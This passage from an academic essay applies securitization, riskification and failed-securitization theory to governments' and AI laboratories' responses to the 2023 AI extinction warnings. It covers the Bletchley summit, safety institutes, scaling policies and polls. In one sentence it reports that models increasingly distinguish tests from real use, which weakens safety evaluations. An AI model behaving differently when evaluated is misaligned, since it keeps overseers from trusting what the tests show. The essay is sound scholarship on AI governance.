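This reading would also explain much less if rivalry made no difference. One test is to compare how Washington treated Beijing with how it treated London or Brussels, where fear of a rival was not an obstacle. If rivalry kept the macrosecuritization incomplete, friendly governments that accepted the warning should have been readier to adopt extraordinary measures among themselves, such as a common halt to the largest training runs. If they too chose testing, reporting and expert advice instead, something other than fear of China was shaping their response.

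Russia poses a smaller problem. Sears had concluded in an earlier paper that only three states could destroy humanity, and he counted Russia with the United States and China as the great powers. But Russia resisted the warning in the Security Council and took no part in the Bletchley summit. A strict follower of Sears would have to say that consensus was never possible. An analyst who looks only at AI could reply that Russia had no laboratory close to the leading ones, and that agreement between the United States and China, which did, would have been enough at first.

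## Second reading: the danger was turned into a risk to be managed

In the autumn of 2023 the United States and its closest allies had little reason to fear one another, yet they did not agree among themselves to halt the largest training runs. In its code of conduct, the G7 instead asked developers to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system. Within days Britain and the United States had each announced a public institute to test advanced models. Rivalry with China cannot explain why the allies chose these measures over a halt among themselves. Riskification offers an explanation, which is that governments acted on the warning but treated the danger as a risk to be managed.

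The term "riskification" comes from *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry 2012), which used climate change as its example. Most of the relevant later studies also concern climate. The argument that the 2023 warning about AI was a riskification therefore applies Corry's general theory to a new subject and is not his own conclusion.

### How a risk differs from a threat

When Corry wrote, several authors were claiming that risk had become the new security. They thought governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against dangers that were hypothetical or well short of existential. Corry saw this as a problem for the theory, because a concept of securitization that covers both a declaration of war and a flood insurance scheme no longer distinguishes anything. He proposed that people who present an issue as a risk perform a separate speech act, and insisted that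 risk politics is "not an instance of securitisation".

A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army at the border, while a risk concerns what Corry calls the conditions of possibility, the circumstances that allow harm to happen. For a town on a low coast, tonight's storm surge is a direct cause, and the mayor can order people to leave. The conditions include the sea level, the state of the dykes and the houses on the flood plain. The town can't defeat these conditions as it might an enemy. It can change them only slowly, and some of them come from things the residents want.

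Riskification also treats the thing being protected as something people can govern and strengthen, and its own habits are usually part of the danger. A coastal society, for example, lowers its flood risk by changing how it builds and what it burns. By contrast, nobody expects a state under attack to reform itself before it fights back. Corry calls riskification "second-order" security politics because its policies work on the conditions in which threats arise.

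Risk politics also has a different timetable. An emergency is supposed to end when the enemy surrenders or the epidemic dies out, if not sooner. Risk politics calls for long-term precaution, so officials act before they have proof, leave a margin for error and keep monitoring the risk.

Corry tested the idea by rereading scholars who had said that climate change was securitized. They had some grounds, since political leaders had called it a threat to survival and Britain brought it before the UN Security Council in 2007, as it later did with AI. But the measures that followed were mostly emissions targets, flood defences and adaptation plans. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* (2023) reports that Diez and others concluded that talk of climate security had not led to extraordinary policies, and that a distant and uncertain danger fits the original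 theory badly. Climate change looks like a failed securitization when judged as a threat, but by Corry's standard it can count as a fairly successful riskification. Someone who applies only the first standard to AI may likewise mistake a riskification for a failed securitization.

### Where normal politics comes in

Corry mainly contrasts threats with risks, but an official who manages an issue calmly may be practising neither kind of security politics. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) therefore set out three ideal types. Threatification is their name for classic securitization. In riskification, experts treat a serious danger as always present and keep building the capacity to deal with it. The third type, normal policymaking, has little to do with security, and their example is education policy.

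The types differ in what people claim (the grammar), what action they urge (the political imperative) and what the claim makes legitimate (the effect).

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | An identifiable danger is about to destroy something valuable | Present conditions could lead to serious harm | A policy has costs and benefits that people weigh differently |
| Political imperative | Defend it now | Govern the conditions and make society more resilient | Bargain and legislate |
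| Effect | Emergency powers, often with secrecy | Precaution, safety margins and long-term planning by experts | Ordinary laws and budgets |

In practice the last two columns are hard to tell apart, because a ministry can run a new security policy through its existing committees without announcing a change. In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) studied policy in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and found cases of risk-oriented securitization that governments presented as "business as usual".

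These researchers also disagree with Corry by putting threat and risk on one scale, with classical securitization at the top, normal policymaking at the bottom and degrees of riskification in between. Barquet and colleagues accordingly describe the rise of risk-oriented thinking as a "softer" version of securitization. If threat and risk do belong on one scale, a government that set up a testing institute in response to the 2023 warnings had partly accepted the securitizing move, and the second reading becomes a version of the first. For Corry, a government could set up any number of such institutes without moving towards emergency politics. The two readings are rivals only under his definition, which also agrees better with the strict definition of securitization from the 1998 book.

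### The case for 2023

*The collective securitisation of climate change* (Morsut and Rhinard, 2025) uses three indicators to tell the two logics apart in 388 documents from the United Nations and the European Union. The first is a change in language from urgent threats to vulnerabilities that need continuous management. The second is a greater reliance on technical experts, and the third is the use of tools such as models, guidelines and assessment matrices in place of military ones. The paper does not discuss AI, but an analyst can check each indicator against the record of 2023.

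The Bletchley Declaration uses much of the language of risk. Its signatories accepted that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They mentioned misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and problems of control if a system does not follow human intentions. The declaration does not mention human extinction. The signatories also attributed the danger to conditions more than to enemies. Developers did not fully understand what their models could do, capabilities were changing quickly, and investment was accelerating. The signatories called it especially urgent to understand the risks better and work out how to address them.

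They then agreed to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them that kept pace with the technology. They also agreed to develop "risk-based policies" in their own countries, with more transparency from companies, better measures of what models can do and more expertise inside government. They left each country free to take its own approach, recommended regulation that was proportionate and favourable to innovation, and planned further meetings, but set no limit on what anyone could build.

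The summit's programme followed the same pattern. Four of the first day's round tables covered the risks from misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and the spread of AI through society. Others were about what developers, governments and scientists should do about these risks. Some of the scientists thought loss of control could end the human species, but the programme listed it as one risk among several.

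A week earlier, Rishi Sunak had made the same change within a single speech. He told an audience in London on 26 October that AI might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of it completely. He cited the extinction statement of 30 May. Then he said that people did not need to lose sleep over this now, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He announced a safety institute instead. A securitizing actor would be unlikely to reassure his audience in this way.

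Experts gained influence, as the second indicator requires. The governments at Bletchley backed a report that would tell them what scientists knew about AI and where they disagreed, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, agreed to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025.

By the 2026 edition, loss of control had become one entry, listed under malfunctions, in a catalogue of risks that also includes fraud, cyberattacks and effects on jobs. The report also covers what general-purpose AI can do and how people can manage its risks. More than 100 experts contributed, advised by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. They disagree about how likely loss of control is, and the report recommends no particular policy. They also describe an "evidence dilemma"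 in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. This is close to the problem of precaution that Corry had in mind.

Governments and companies provided the tools together. Britain's institute was to test advanced models, research safety and share information, and the government said the institute was not a regulator. Vice President Harris announced the American institute during her visit to London, and the Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency best known for measurement. Japan, Singapore and several other countries set up or designated similar bodies the following year. An army has no obvious role in this work, although Biden's executive order based its reporting requirement for the largest models on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

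Before the summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and required stronger precautions at each level. Anthropic would repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, with a safety buffer so that no model would cross a threshold unnoticed between tests. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that scored models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and autonomy.

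These policies contain the clearest example of the change. The signatories of the March letter had demanded an immediate pause. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pause became a step in a procedure, triggered by the result of a test that the company itself would run.

The weakness of this reading is that governments took rather little precaution. A strongly precautionary government would have made developers show that a model was safe before they trained or released it. The March letter came close to this, since its signatories wanted powerful systems developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. At Bletchley, however, governments promised to learn more while development continued. The events of 2023 therefore fit Corry's model better in the methods governments adopted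 than in how strictly they restrained developers.

### Had officials changed their language at all?

Riskification requires that something changed in response to the 2023 warnings. Much of the evidence above would look the same if officials had kept talking as they did before.

Policymakers had been discussing AI in terms of risk for years before the 2023 warning. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles that included systematic risk management at each stage of an AI system's life. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that divided uses of AI by level of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring by governments, and to impose duties on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. It took this approach largely from European product safety law, and concern about human extinction played no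 part in it.

In the United States, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks before the pause letter. Congress had asked for it in a law that took effect in January 2021. The framework organises companies' work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It even advises them to safely stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. When the American safety institute opened in the same agency ten months later, after the public warnings about AI, it used similar vocabulary.

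Before 2023, the British government had also said that it took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) whose goals did not match human ones. It said this in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, which was a plan for economic growth.

The climate studies help to judge how damaging this is. According to *Threatification, riskification, or normal politics*, extreme weather in 2005 moved Swedish adaptation policy from a non-political issue towards riskification. The Netherlands had no such clear break, because it had protected itself against the sea for centuries and already had its own flood laws and institutions. Dutch policymakers used climate change as a wake-up call to speed up this work. AI in 2023 resembles the Dutch case more, because the warnings reached governments that already had a way of handling the subject.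 Any effect the warnings had would therefore show up as faster or broader policy work.

The European proposal of 2021 concerned particular uses of AI and largely ignored general-purpose models, which can do many things. The final Act, on which negotiators agreed in December 2023, imposes extra duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". One of its recitals refers to international approaches and then mentions unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent, in almost the same words as the Bletchley Declaration. Morsut and Rhinard found something similar in climate policy, where the UN's risk-oriented approach shaped what the EU later did. But by December 2022 the member states already wanted rules for general-purpose AI, and the success of ChatGPT would have pushed legislators in that direction even without the letters. The recital shows that one of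 the main fears expressed in the warnings entered European risk law, but not that the law would have left such models unregulated without them.

The British taskforce is better evidence. In April 2023 the government gave it £100 million to help the country build and adopt large AI models. By the summer its main purpose was safety research, and in November it became the safety institute. A government continuing its old policy would have had no reason to redirect the money. The change came in the same months as the warnings and Sunak's talks with the company heads.

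Existing institutions may also have shaped the response without making it meaningless. Barquet and colleagues expect the organisation of government, old beliefs about danger and established networks of interested parties to alter or block a new security claim. In Washington the claim reached an agency that writes standards, and in Brussels it reached people drafting a product safety law. Both turned it into what they already knew how to produce. This more modest version of the second reading fits the evidence better, because it doesn't require anyone to have decided to replace a threat with a risk.

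This reading also makes the boundary with normal politics harder to draw. *Securitization of local adaptation* (Jochemsen and Mees, 2024) found risk language, more safety officials and new risk tools in the Dutch city of Dordrecht, yet concluded that securitization "remains largely absent". The city still treated adaptation as a task shared by many departments. An analyst could say the same of American AI policy, in which safety institutes coexisted with measures on discrimination, privacy and jobs.

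The warnings themselves also complicate this reading, because they were not pure threat language. The sentence of 30 May calls for mitigating a *risk* of extinction and compares AI with pandemics, which have no intentions either. It began recasting the danger as a risk before any government joined in. The March letter suits the second reading better, because governments declined to order the halt its signatories wanted.

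### Why critics distrust risk management

Corry thought that riskification had dangers of its own, and other scholars have examined them more closely. In *Governing terrorism through risk*, Aradau and van Munster (2007) studied what governments did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ordinary insurance works because the insurer can estimate how often an accident happens and pay for the damage. This does not work for catastrophic terrorism, because the damage may be irreparable and nobody can calculate the probability of an attack.

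According to Aradau and van Munster, governments still tried to manage the risk of such attacks, adding a precautionary approach to their older methods. Under this approach, they treat any level of risk as unacceptable, plan for the worst case, assume serious and irreversible damage, and shift the burden of proof to the suspect. Since the next terrorist could be anyone, they extend surveillance to the whole population.

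The measures never fully succeed, because no one can know the future. In their account, this failure is "the very motor of the continuous requirement for new technologies and more knowledge" and does not discredit the effort. They describe a permanent adjustment of risk management, which is close to permanent insecurity. Diez and others, quoted in the Dutch study, speak of "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency".

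AI testing is somewhat like this. The work starts again with each new model, and a model that passes may still have dangers the tests missed. The 2026 safety report notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes a good result less reassuring. The natural response is to build better tests. Critics might add that this suits the companies, because the danger never becomes urgent enough to stop their work or small enough to make their expertise unnecessary.

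The comparison with terrorism has limits, though. The precautionary measures Aradau and van Munster describe targeted people, and governments detained some of them without trial. A safety institute examines software, and it mainly burdens wealthy firms, which in 2023 could largely decide what to submit. Permanent oversight is also not always a sign of trouble. Airline passengers, for example, do not feel that they live in an emergency, although aviation authorities have inspected aircraft for generations.

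Aradau and van Munster raise a more serious problem for Corry's distinction because they treat the invasion of Iraq, which securitization theory explains neatly, as a case of precautionary risk. Blair defended his decision in 2004 by stressing how uncertain intelligence is, and asked his critics, "would you prefer us to act, even if it turns out to be wrong?" If risk reasoning can lead to war, precaution does not guarantee calm long-term planning. The same reasoning could justify closing an AI laboratory overnight on a mere suspicion. No government drew that conclusion from the 2023 warnings, and the second reading depends on this restraint as well as on the vocabulary of risk.

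Barquet and colleagues worry about how treating climate change as a risk affects democracy. In the four cities they studied, it depoliticized the issue because technical work displaced wider questions about society. Technocratic methods and a lack of urgency also made bolder strategies less likely. At Bletchley, the discussion shifted from whether anyone should build such powerful systems to how to evaluate them. That shift disadvantaged people who wanted a moratorium and those who, like Emily Bender, wanted attention on the companies' present conduct.

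A simpler objection, for someone who believes the May statement, is that risk managers accept some remaining risk and learn from accidents. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so a remaining chance of it may be intolerable even if the same chance of a bridge collapse would be acceptable.

### Cooperation without an enemy

Defenders of this approach can argue that calling something a threat usually means blaming someone, and American and Chinese leaders could readily blame each other. Describing the danger as a risk that arises from poorly understood technology avoids blaming either country. Each can admit that its own laboratories are part of the problem without admitting that the other side was right, and scientists can work on the problem while diplomats quarrel.

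This would explain why China could accept the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington tightened its chip controls. The signatories condemned nobody and gave up no weapon or technology. They agreed that a danger existed and that each would study and regulate it in its own way. China also nominated an expert to the panel behind the safety report. Sears would have considered such an agreement a poor substitute for a consensus on survival. A defender of riskification would answer that such a consensus had rarely been available, and that Baruch's far bolder plan produced no inspectors.

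Cooperation narrowed as it became more practical. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. The United States, the EU, Japan and others took part, but China did not. China also did not belong to the international network of safety institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Testing a model can reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use, so governments had security reasons to be selective about their partners. Rival powers could describe the risks in similar terms, but they shared much less of the work of managing them, because fear of a rival limited the riskification too.

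### Findings that would count against riskification

The most damaging discovery would be that nothing changed in 2023. If internal papers showed that British and American officials had planned their institutes and testing programmes before March, and for the same reasons, the warnings would have publicized an existing policy, and normal politics would be the right description. The known history of the British taskforce is evidence against this, but it remains plausible for the American institute.

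Evidence of emergency action would count against the riskification reading. A secret order to stop a training run, or a plan to take control of a laboratory, would mean that some government had accepted the warning as a threat and used the language of risk to keep the public calm. The same evidence would weaken the claim that the securitizing move failed.

The tools might also have had no effect on the conditions that make harm possible. If developers never changed or delayed a model because of a test, risk management would have been a way of rejecting the warnings without saying so. The 2026 safety report offers some evidence that the tools later mattered. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This was precautionary in Corry's sense, since the companies acted without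 proof of harm, but they made the decision themselves and still released the models.

Finally, riskification is a long-term policy, so its institutions have to last. Governments that abandoned their testing bodies within a few years, or gave them a different purpose, would have been responding to a wave of public concern rather than governing a risk. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the new name is weak evidence of a new purpose unless the institute's work also changed.

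## Third reading: the key audiences refused the claim

The six months that the signatories of the pause letter had asked for ended on 22 September 2023. By then, no leading laboratory had announced a pause, and no government had imposed a moratorium. Anyone who calls the episode a failed securitization starts from these two refusals. On this reading, the audiences offered the testing institutes and safety policies of that autumn instead of the pause the speakers had requested.

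The main works on failed securitization and on audiences appeared before 2023, so this reading applies general theories to a new case. Those works also define failure in different ways.

### Four accounts of failure

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wrote in 1998 that they were mainly interested in successful securitizations. Ruzicka (2019), in *Failed Securitization*, thinks this was a mistake. A scholar who studies only the claims that worked cannot tell why they worked, because similar speakers in similar circumstances may have failed elsewhere. Nobody has counted how many securitizing moves fail, but he thinks most of them may. He also suspects a "frequency illusion", in which memorable cases seem more common than they are. The same error is easy to make with AI, because a European president reading out a warning about extinction is more memorable than a company carrying on as before.

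Ruzicka suggests several reasons why a move might fail. The speaker may not know how to talk about security in a particular setting. An accusation of witchcraft, for example, would be received very differently in Salem, Massachusetts, today than in the seventeenth century. The speaker may lack authority with the audience. The supposed threat may be hard to securitize, as nuclear weapons were when Barack Obama called for their abolition and then oversaw a large upgrade of the American arsenal. Or the audience may reject the claim, as many Liberians did in 2014 when they distrusted their government too much to believe its warnings about Ebola.

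Thierry Balzacq had paid more attention to the audience in a 2005 article. According to Léonard and Kaunert's 2011 chapter on the audience, he saw securitization as a sustained effort to persuade a particular group, which judges the claim by what it already knows about the world. A speaker who misreads the group's feelings and needs is likely to fail. Balzacq also argued that policy depends on formal support from the institutions that make decisions, and that moral support is generally not enough.

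Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, turned this distinction into a sequence of two stages. In the identification stage, the general public can give moral support to the idea that an issue is a security matter. In the mobilization stage, parliament decides whether to support extraordinary means of dealing with it. A securitizing move can therefore win the public's support and still fail in parliament.

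Salter complained in 2011 that securitization theory had no coherent model of failure, and proposed one in his chapter *When Securitization Fails*. He treats success as a threshold that an analyst can test by asking four things: whether people discuss the issue as a matter of politics, whether they accept that the threat is existential, whether they accept the proposed solution, and whether anyone receives new or emergency powers. He considers "resonance", the criterion used in the 1998 book, too unstable to evaluate. If nobody receives new powers, he counts the move as rejected, even if the audience accepted both the threat and the solution.

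Salter's main example is Total Information Awareness, an American programme to search for terrorists in records of people's purchases, travel, prescriptions and much else. Officials at the Pentagon's research agency accepted the case for it and funded it from January 2002. Once the programme became a public controversy, librarians and civil liberties groups campaigned against it, and in July 2003 the Senate stopped its funding. Salter points out that these opponents rejected the powers the officials wanted without denying that terrorism was an existential threat.

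The public was fairly receptive to the AI warnings, but the institutions with power were not. A scholar who follows Salter would call that a failure, while one who follows Roe could say that the securitizing move had completed its first stage.

### The laboratories carried on

The pause letter was dated 22 March. The next day, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched an AI company, xAI, in July and released a chatbot in November. Google told developers on 10 May that it was training a model called Gemini, which it released in December. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that training the largest version of Gemini had taken more computing power than training GPT-4.

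Gemini is the clearest case of refusal, because the signatories had asked only for a halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4, not to plugins or smaller models. OpenAI is harder to classify. Altman told a Senate committee on 16 May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. The laboratory that most alarmed the signatories came close to observing the six-month pause they wanted. But it had made no promise, and Altman had criticised the letter. An analyst who looked only at conduct might mistake an ordinary gap between two products for acceptance of the warning.

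The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told *The Guardian* in September 2023 that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", so that no company could stop alone. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that some of the letter's other signatories had said much the same that spring. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said the companies had no wish to destroy the world but did not trust one another to pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, was less charitable and doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers or ethicists stop them.

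These explanations lead to different verdicts. Suppose three laboratories all believe the warning and would prefer a common pause to a race, but each most fears being the only one to stop. All three will carry on because they cannot coordinate, even though the speakers have persuaded them. If Perilli is right, however, the listeners heard the warning but put their own ambitions first, which is much closer to refusal.

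A company that wants to pause but can't because of competition should welcome a rule that also binds its rivals, so the companies' lobbying is a partial test of whether competition was what stopped them. Altman asked the Senate in May for an agency to license the most powerful models. In June, however, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly asked a government to order the pause. Tegmark's account rests on private conversations, and executives had an obvious reason to tell a critic that they agreed with him but could do nothing.

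If Tegmark is right, the laboratories were the wrong audience for the demand. Léonard and Kaunert quote Juha Vuori's view that an audience must be able to provide what the speaker is trying to obtain. No single laboratory could provide a general pause, but a government could at least impose one on the companies in its territory.

### Speakers who had to persuade themselves

The laboratory heads who signed the May statement became securitizing actors, but they were also part of its audience, because they ran the companies whose work would have to change. Securitization theory assumes that a speaker needs something from someone else, but these speakers could have slowed their own research without anyone's permission.

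Ruzicka's example of Obama is the closest parallel. Obama wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and had unrivalled authority over his country's arsenal, yet he modernised it as a matter of security policy. A leader can sincerely want a world without such weapons and still refuse to give up his own, partly because rivals have them too. The head of an AI laboratory who believed that less careful competitors would take the lead could reason the same way. On this interpretation, the signatories were sincere and were asking governments to impose on everyone what no company would do alone.

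In terms of Salter's questions, the laboratory heads accepted that the threat was existential, but the May statement proposed no solution for them to accept or refuse. The March letter did propose one, which they declined.

Their double role may also have weakened the warning with other audiences, who could see that the speakers were still building what they warned about. Geoffrey Hinton was more persuasive. He left Google in May so he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. Giving up a senior post is better evidence of belief than signing a one-sentence statement, but few people at the leading laboratories did anything comparable that year.

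### Researchers divided

The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply. They objected to the letter's talk of powerful digital minds and said it ignored harms AI companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, the taking of data on a mass scale and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose what was in their training data and to answer for what their products did.

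Others thought the danger itself was far-fetched. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world as preposterous. In July more than 1,300 people signed an open letter describing AI as a force for good and not an existential threat, organised by BCS, the British professional body for computing. *Nature* urged readers in a June editorial to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI posed risks today.

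Ruzicka expects opponents of a securitizing move to argue that the matter is not a security issue, that the real security issue lies elsewhere, or that other issues must take precedence because resources are limited. He adds in a footnote that they may attack the speaker instead. All four responses appeared in 2023. LeCun and the BCS signatories made the first argument, and Bender and her colleagues came closest to the second, although they spoke more of harm and power than of security. The editorial in *Nature* made the third. Critics who called the warnings a marketing exercise by the companies attacked the speaker.

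Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the factual part of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic AI. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms remained their greater concern. This weakens the charge as it applies to the public. Ministers, journalists and research funders may still have neglected present harms, because they have to divide limited time and money between the two problems.

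Researchers as a group did not reject the possibility of extinction either. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5 per cent. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. Only about 15 per cent of the people contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that the scientific audience refused the claim. Many researchers seem to have thought that the danger was possible but that a pause was the wrong response, which in Salter's terms means they rejected the solution.

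### Governments discussed the danger along with everything else

A week after the pause letter, the British government published a white paper on its "pro-innovation" approach to AI, which left oversight to existing regulators. The paper is weak evidence that the government rejected the letter's warning, since officials had written most of it earlier. Events in the following months are better evidence. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including outside testing of models, ways of marking AI-generated content, and research on bias and privacy, but did not ask them to pause.

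Governments widened the subject partly because the warning's critics pressed them to. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, told Sunak that his summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The countries at Bletchley then included fairness, bias, privacy and human rights in their declaration alongside the dangers of the most advanced models. A supporter of the third reading would say that officials responded to a demand about survival by making it one of several competing concerns.

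Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act gave the most revealing official reply to the call for a pause, in an open letter published on 17 April. They distanced themselves from the call's more alarming statements, were noncommittal about the scale of the danger, and did not endorse the six-month halt. Yet they agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and asked Biden and von der Leyen to convene a world summit on it.

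Research on how governments choose policies helps to explain such a reply. Léonard and Kaunert borrow a model from the political scientist John Kingdon, who described problems, policies and politics as three streams that run largely independently. Getting officials to pay serious attention to a subject is a separate task from getting them to choose a particular response. The warnings did well at getting attention, but when officials turned to responses, they already had the risk-based policies of earlier years to build on. The advocates of a pause had a demand of a few lines, with no agreed way to verify a halt and no agency to enforce it. Their proposal might have lost to better-prepared ones even if every minister had believed the warning.

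### The public mostly agreed

Opinion polls are the main difficulty for the view that the audiences refused the claim. The five American polls below came from Monmouth University, YouGov, Reuters/Ipsos, the AI Policy Institute and the Pew Research Center. The Reuters/Ipsos poll is the one the Center for AI Safety cited in May.

| Poll in 2023 | Sample | Sponsor | Question, in substance | Result |
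|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January to February | 805 adults | University | Are you worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race? | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| YouGov, April | 20,810 adults | Polling company | More than 1,000 technology leaders have called for a six-month pause on some AI development. Do you support one? | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Reuters and Ipsos, May | 4,415 adults | News agency | Does AI threaten the future of humanity? | 61% agree, 22% disagree |
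| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,001 voters | Advocacy group that favours regulation | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Pew, July to August | 11,201 adults | Non-partisan research centre | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited |

The majorities are large, and the polls' sponsors have different interests, but the wording of the questions matters. YouGov told people that technology leaders wanted a pause, then asked for their opinion, which probably raised support. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to the effective altruism movement, put a different question about a pause to about 2,400 American adults in the same month and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. Pew did not mention extinction, so its respondents may have had jobs or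 privacy in mind. All of these polls covered only the United States.

In the Monmouth poll, taken several weeks before the pause letter, more than half of Americans were already worried about the survival of the human race, up from 44 per cent in 2015. The speakers of 2023 could draw on this worry, but they had not created it. People may have agreed with them because of films, or because ChatGPT had startled them, without having heard of the letter.

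The worry was also rather shallow. Most of the people Rethink Priorities surveyed said that AI worried them little or not at all in their daily lives, and hardly any Americans named AI when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, so politicians who ignored that opinion in 2023 had little reason to expect voters to punish them at an election.

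### Moral support without a mandate

Polls showed public sympathy for a pause, but governments were unwilling to act. This looks like the reverse of Roe's Iraq case, in which Blair had the support of Parliament but not of the public. The advocates of a pause had something like moral support but no formal support, and the laboratories went on working. If a securitization needs formal support to succeed, as Balzacq and Roe both hold, then this one failed despite the public's sympathy.

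The comparison is imperfect because Blair asked Parliament for a vote he could have lost, whereas in 2023 no leading government put a moratorium on advanced AI to its legislature. Legislators therefore never had the chance to withhold their support. The people demanding a moratorium were mostly outside government and had to persuade ministers to adopt the demand before any parliament could decide on it. They failed at that earlier point, between Roe's two stages. His model barely covers it because the securitizing actor in his case was the prime minister.

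This also affects whether "refused" is the right word. A minister who doesn't act on a proposal has not argued against it, and may never have considered it seriously. For Salter this makes no difference, because the absence of new powers is enough for a securitization to have failed. It does matter under Balzacq's account of persuasion, since an audience that nobody properly asked has not resisted persuasion.

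### Why people signed the pause letter

The case for failure also assumes that there was a single claim to refuse. Struckman and Kupiec cast doubt on this in a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in spring 2023. They emailed the first hundred signatories of the March letter whose addresses were public, together with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and they acknowledge that their sample is small and biased. But it records what signatories said within weeks of signing, before they knew how the year would turn out.

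Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Perilli said he did not believe anyone who signed expected one. A large majority also did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

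The signatories agreed that AI development was going too fast, but they worried about different things, such as misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and the use of AI in war. They also wanted to reach different audiences. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia hoped to help companies justify being cautious. James Koppel, who did fear extinction, would have done a lot to persuade one person to take the risks more seriously.

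The letter was a securitizing move even though many of its signatories did not believe in an existential threat. In Austin's account of speech acts, a person who makes a promise without meaning to keep it has still made a promise. Likewise, what the signatories did in public depends on the text they signed, and governments could not know their private reservations. The interviews do show, however, that the number of signatures overstates how many experts believed human survival was at stake.

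They also show how much the verdict depends on which demand an analyst chooses. The laboratories refused the pause. The request to treat extinction as a global priority won wide verbal agreement, but it was too vague for anyone to disobey. For those who mainly wanted attention, the letter was a success. Joe Kwon, another signatory, said he would be happy with its side effects on public awareness and proposed regulation even if the moratorium failed. To speak of one failed securitization in 2023, a scholar has to treat the March demand for a pause as the real one, although most interviewees had not expected anyone to meet it.

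### What the other two readings reply

Supporters of the first two readings can accept nearly all of these facts and deny that they amount to rejection. Residents who ask a council to close a dangerous street and get a lower speed limit instead have still persuaded the council that the street is dangerous. Governments that convened a summit, created testing institutes and commissioned a scientific report had redirected money and attention, which people who reject a warning do not usually do. Liberians who thought their government was lying about Ebola, for example, did not set up committees to study the disease.

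On the first reading, this is partial acceptance of a threat to humanity, and rivalry kept it from going further. On the second, it is acceptance in another form. The facts alone decide little between these readings. On climate change, for example, Ruzicka says securitizing moves have been failing for decades, while Corry saw a riskification.

A defender of the third reading can reasonably reply that officials often respond to an unwelcome demand by taking up the topic without granting the demand. If every summit counted as acceptance, hardly any well-publicised warning could fail, and the concept of securitization would explain nothing. Ruzicka argues more generally that the theory must allow for failure, because otherwise success would depend only on whether speakers had followed the prescribed steps.

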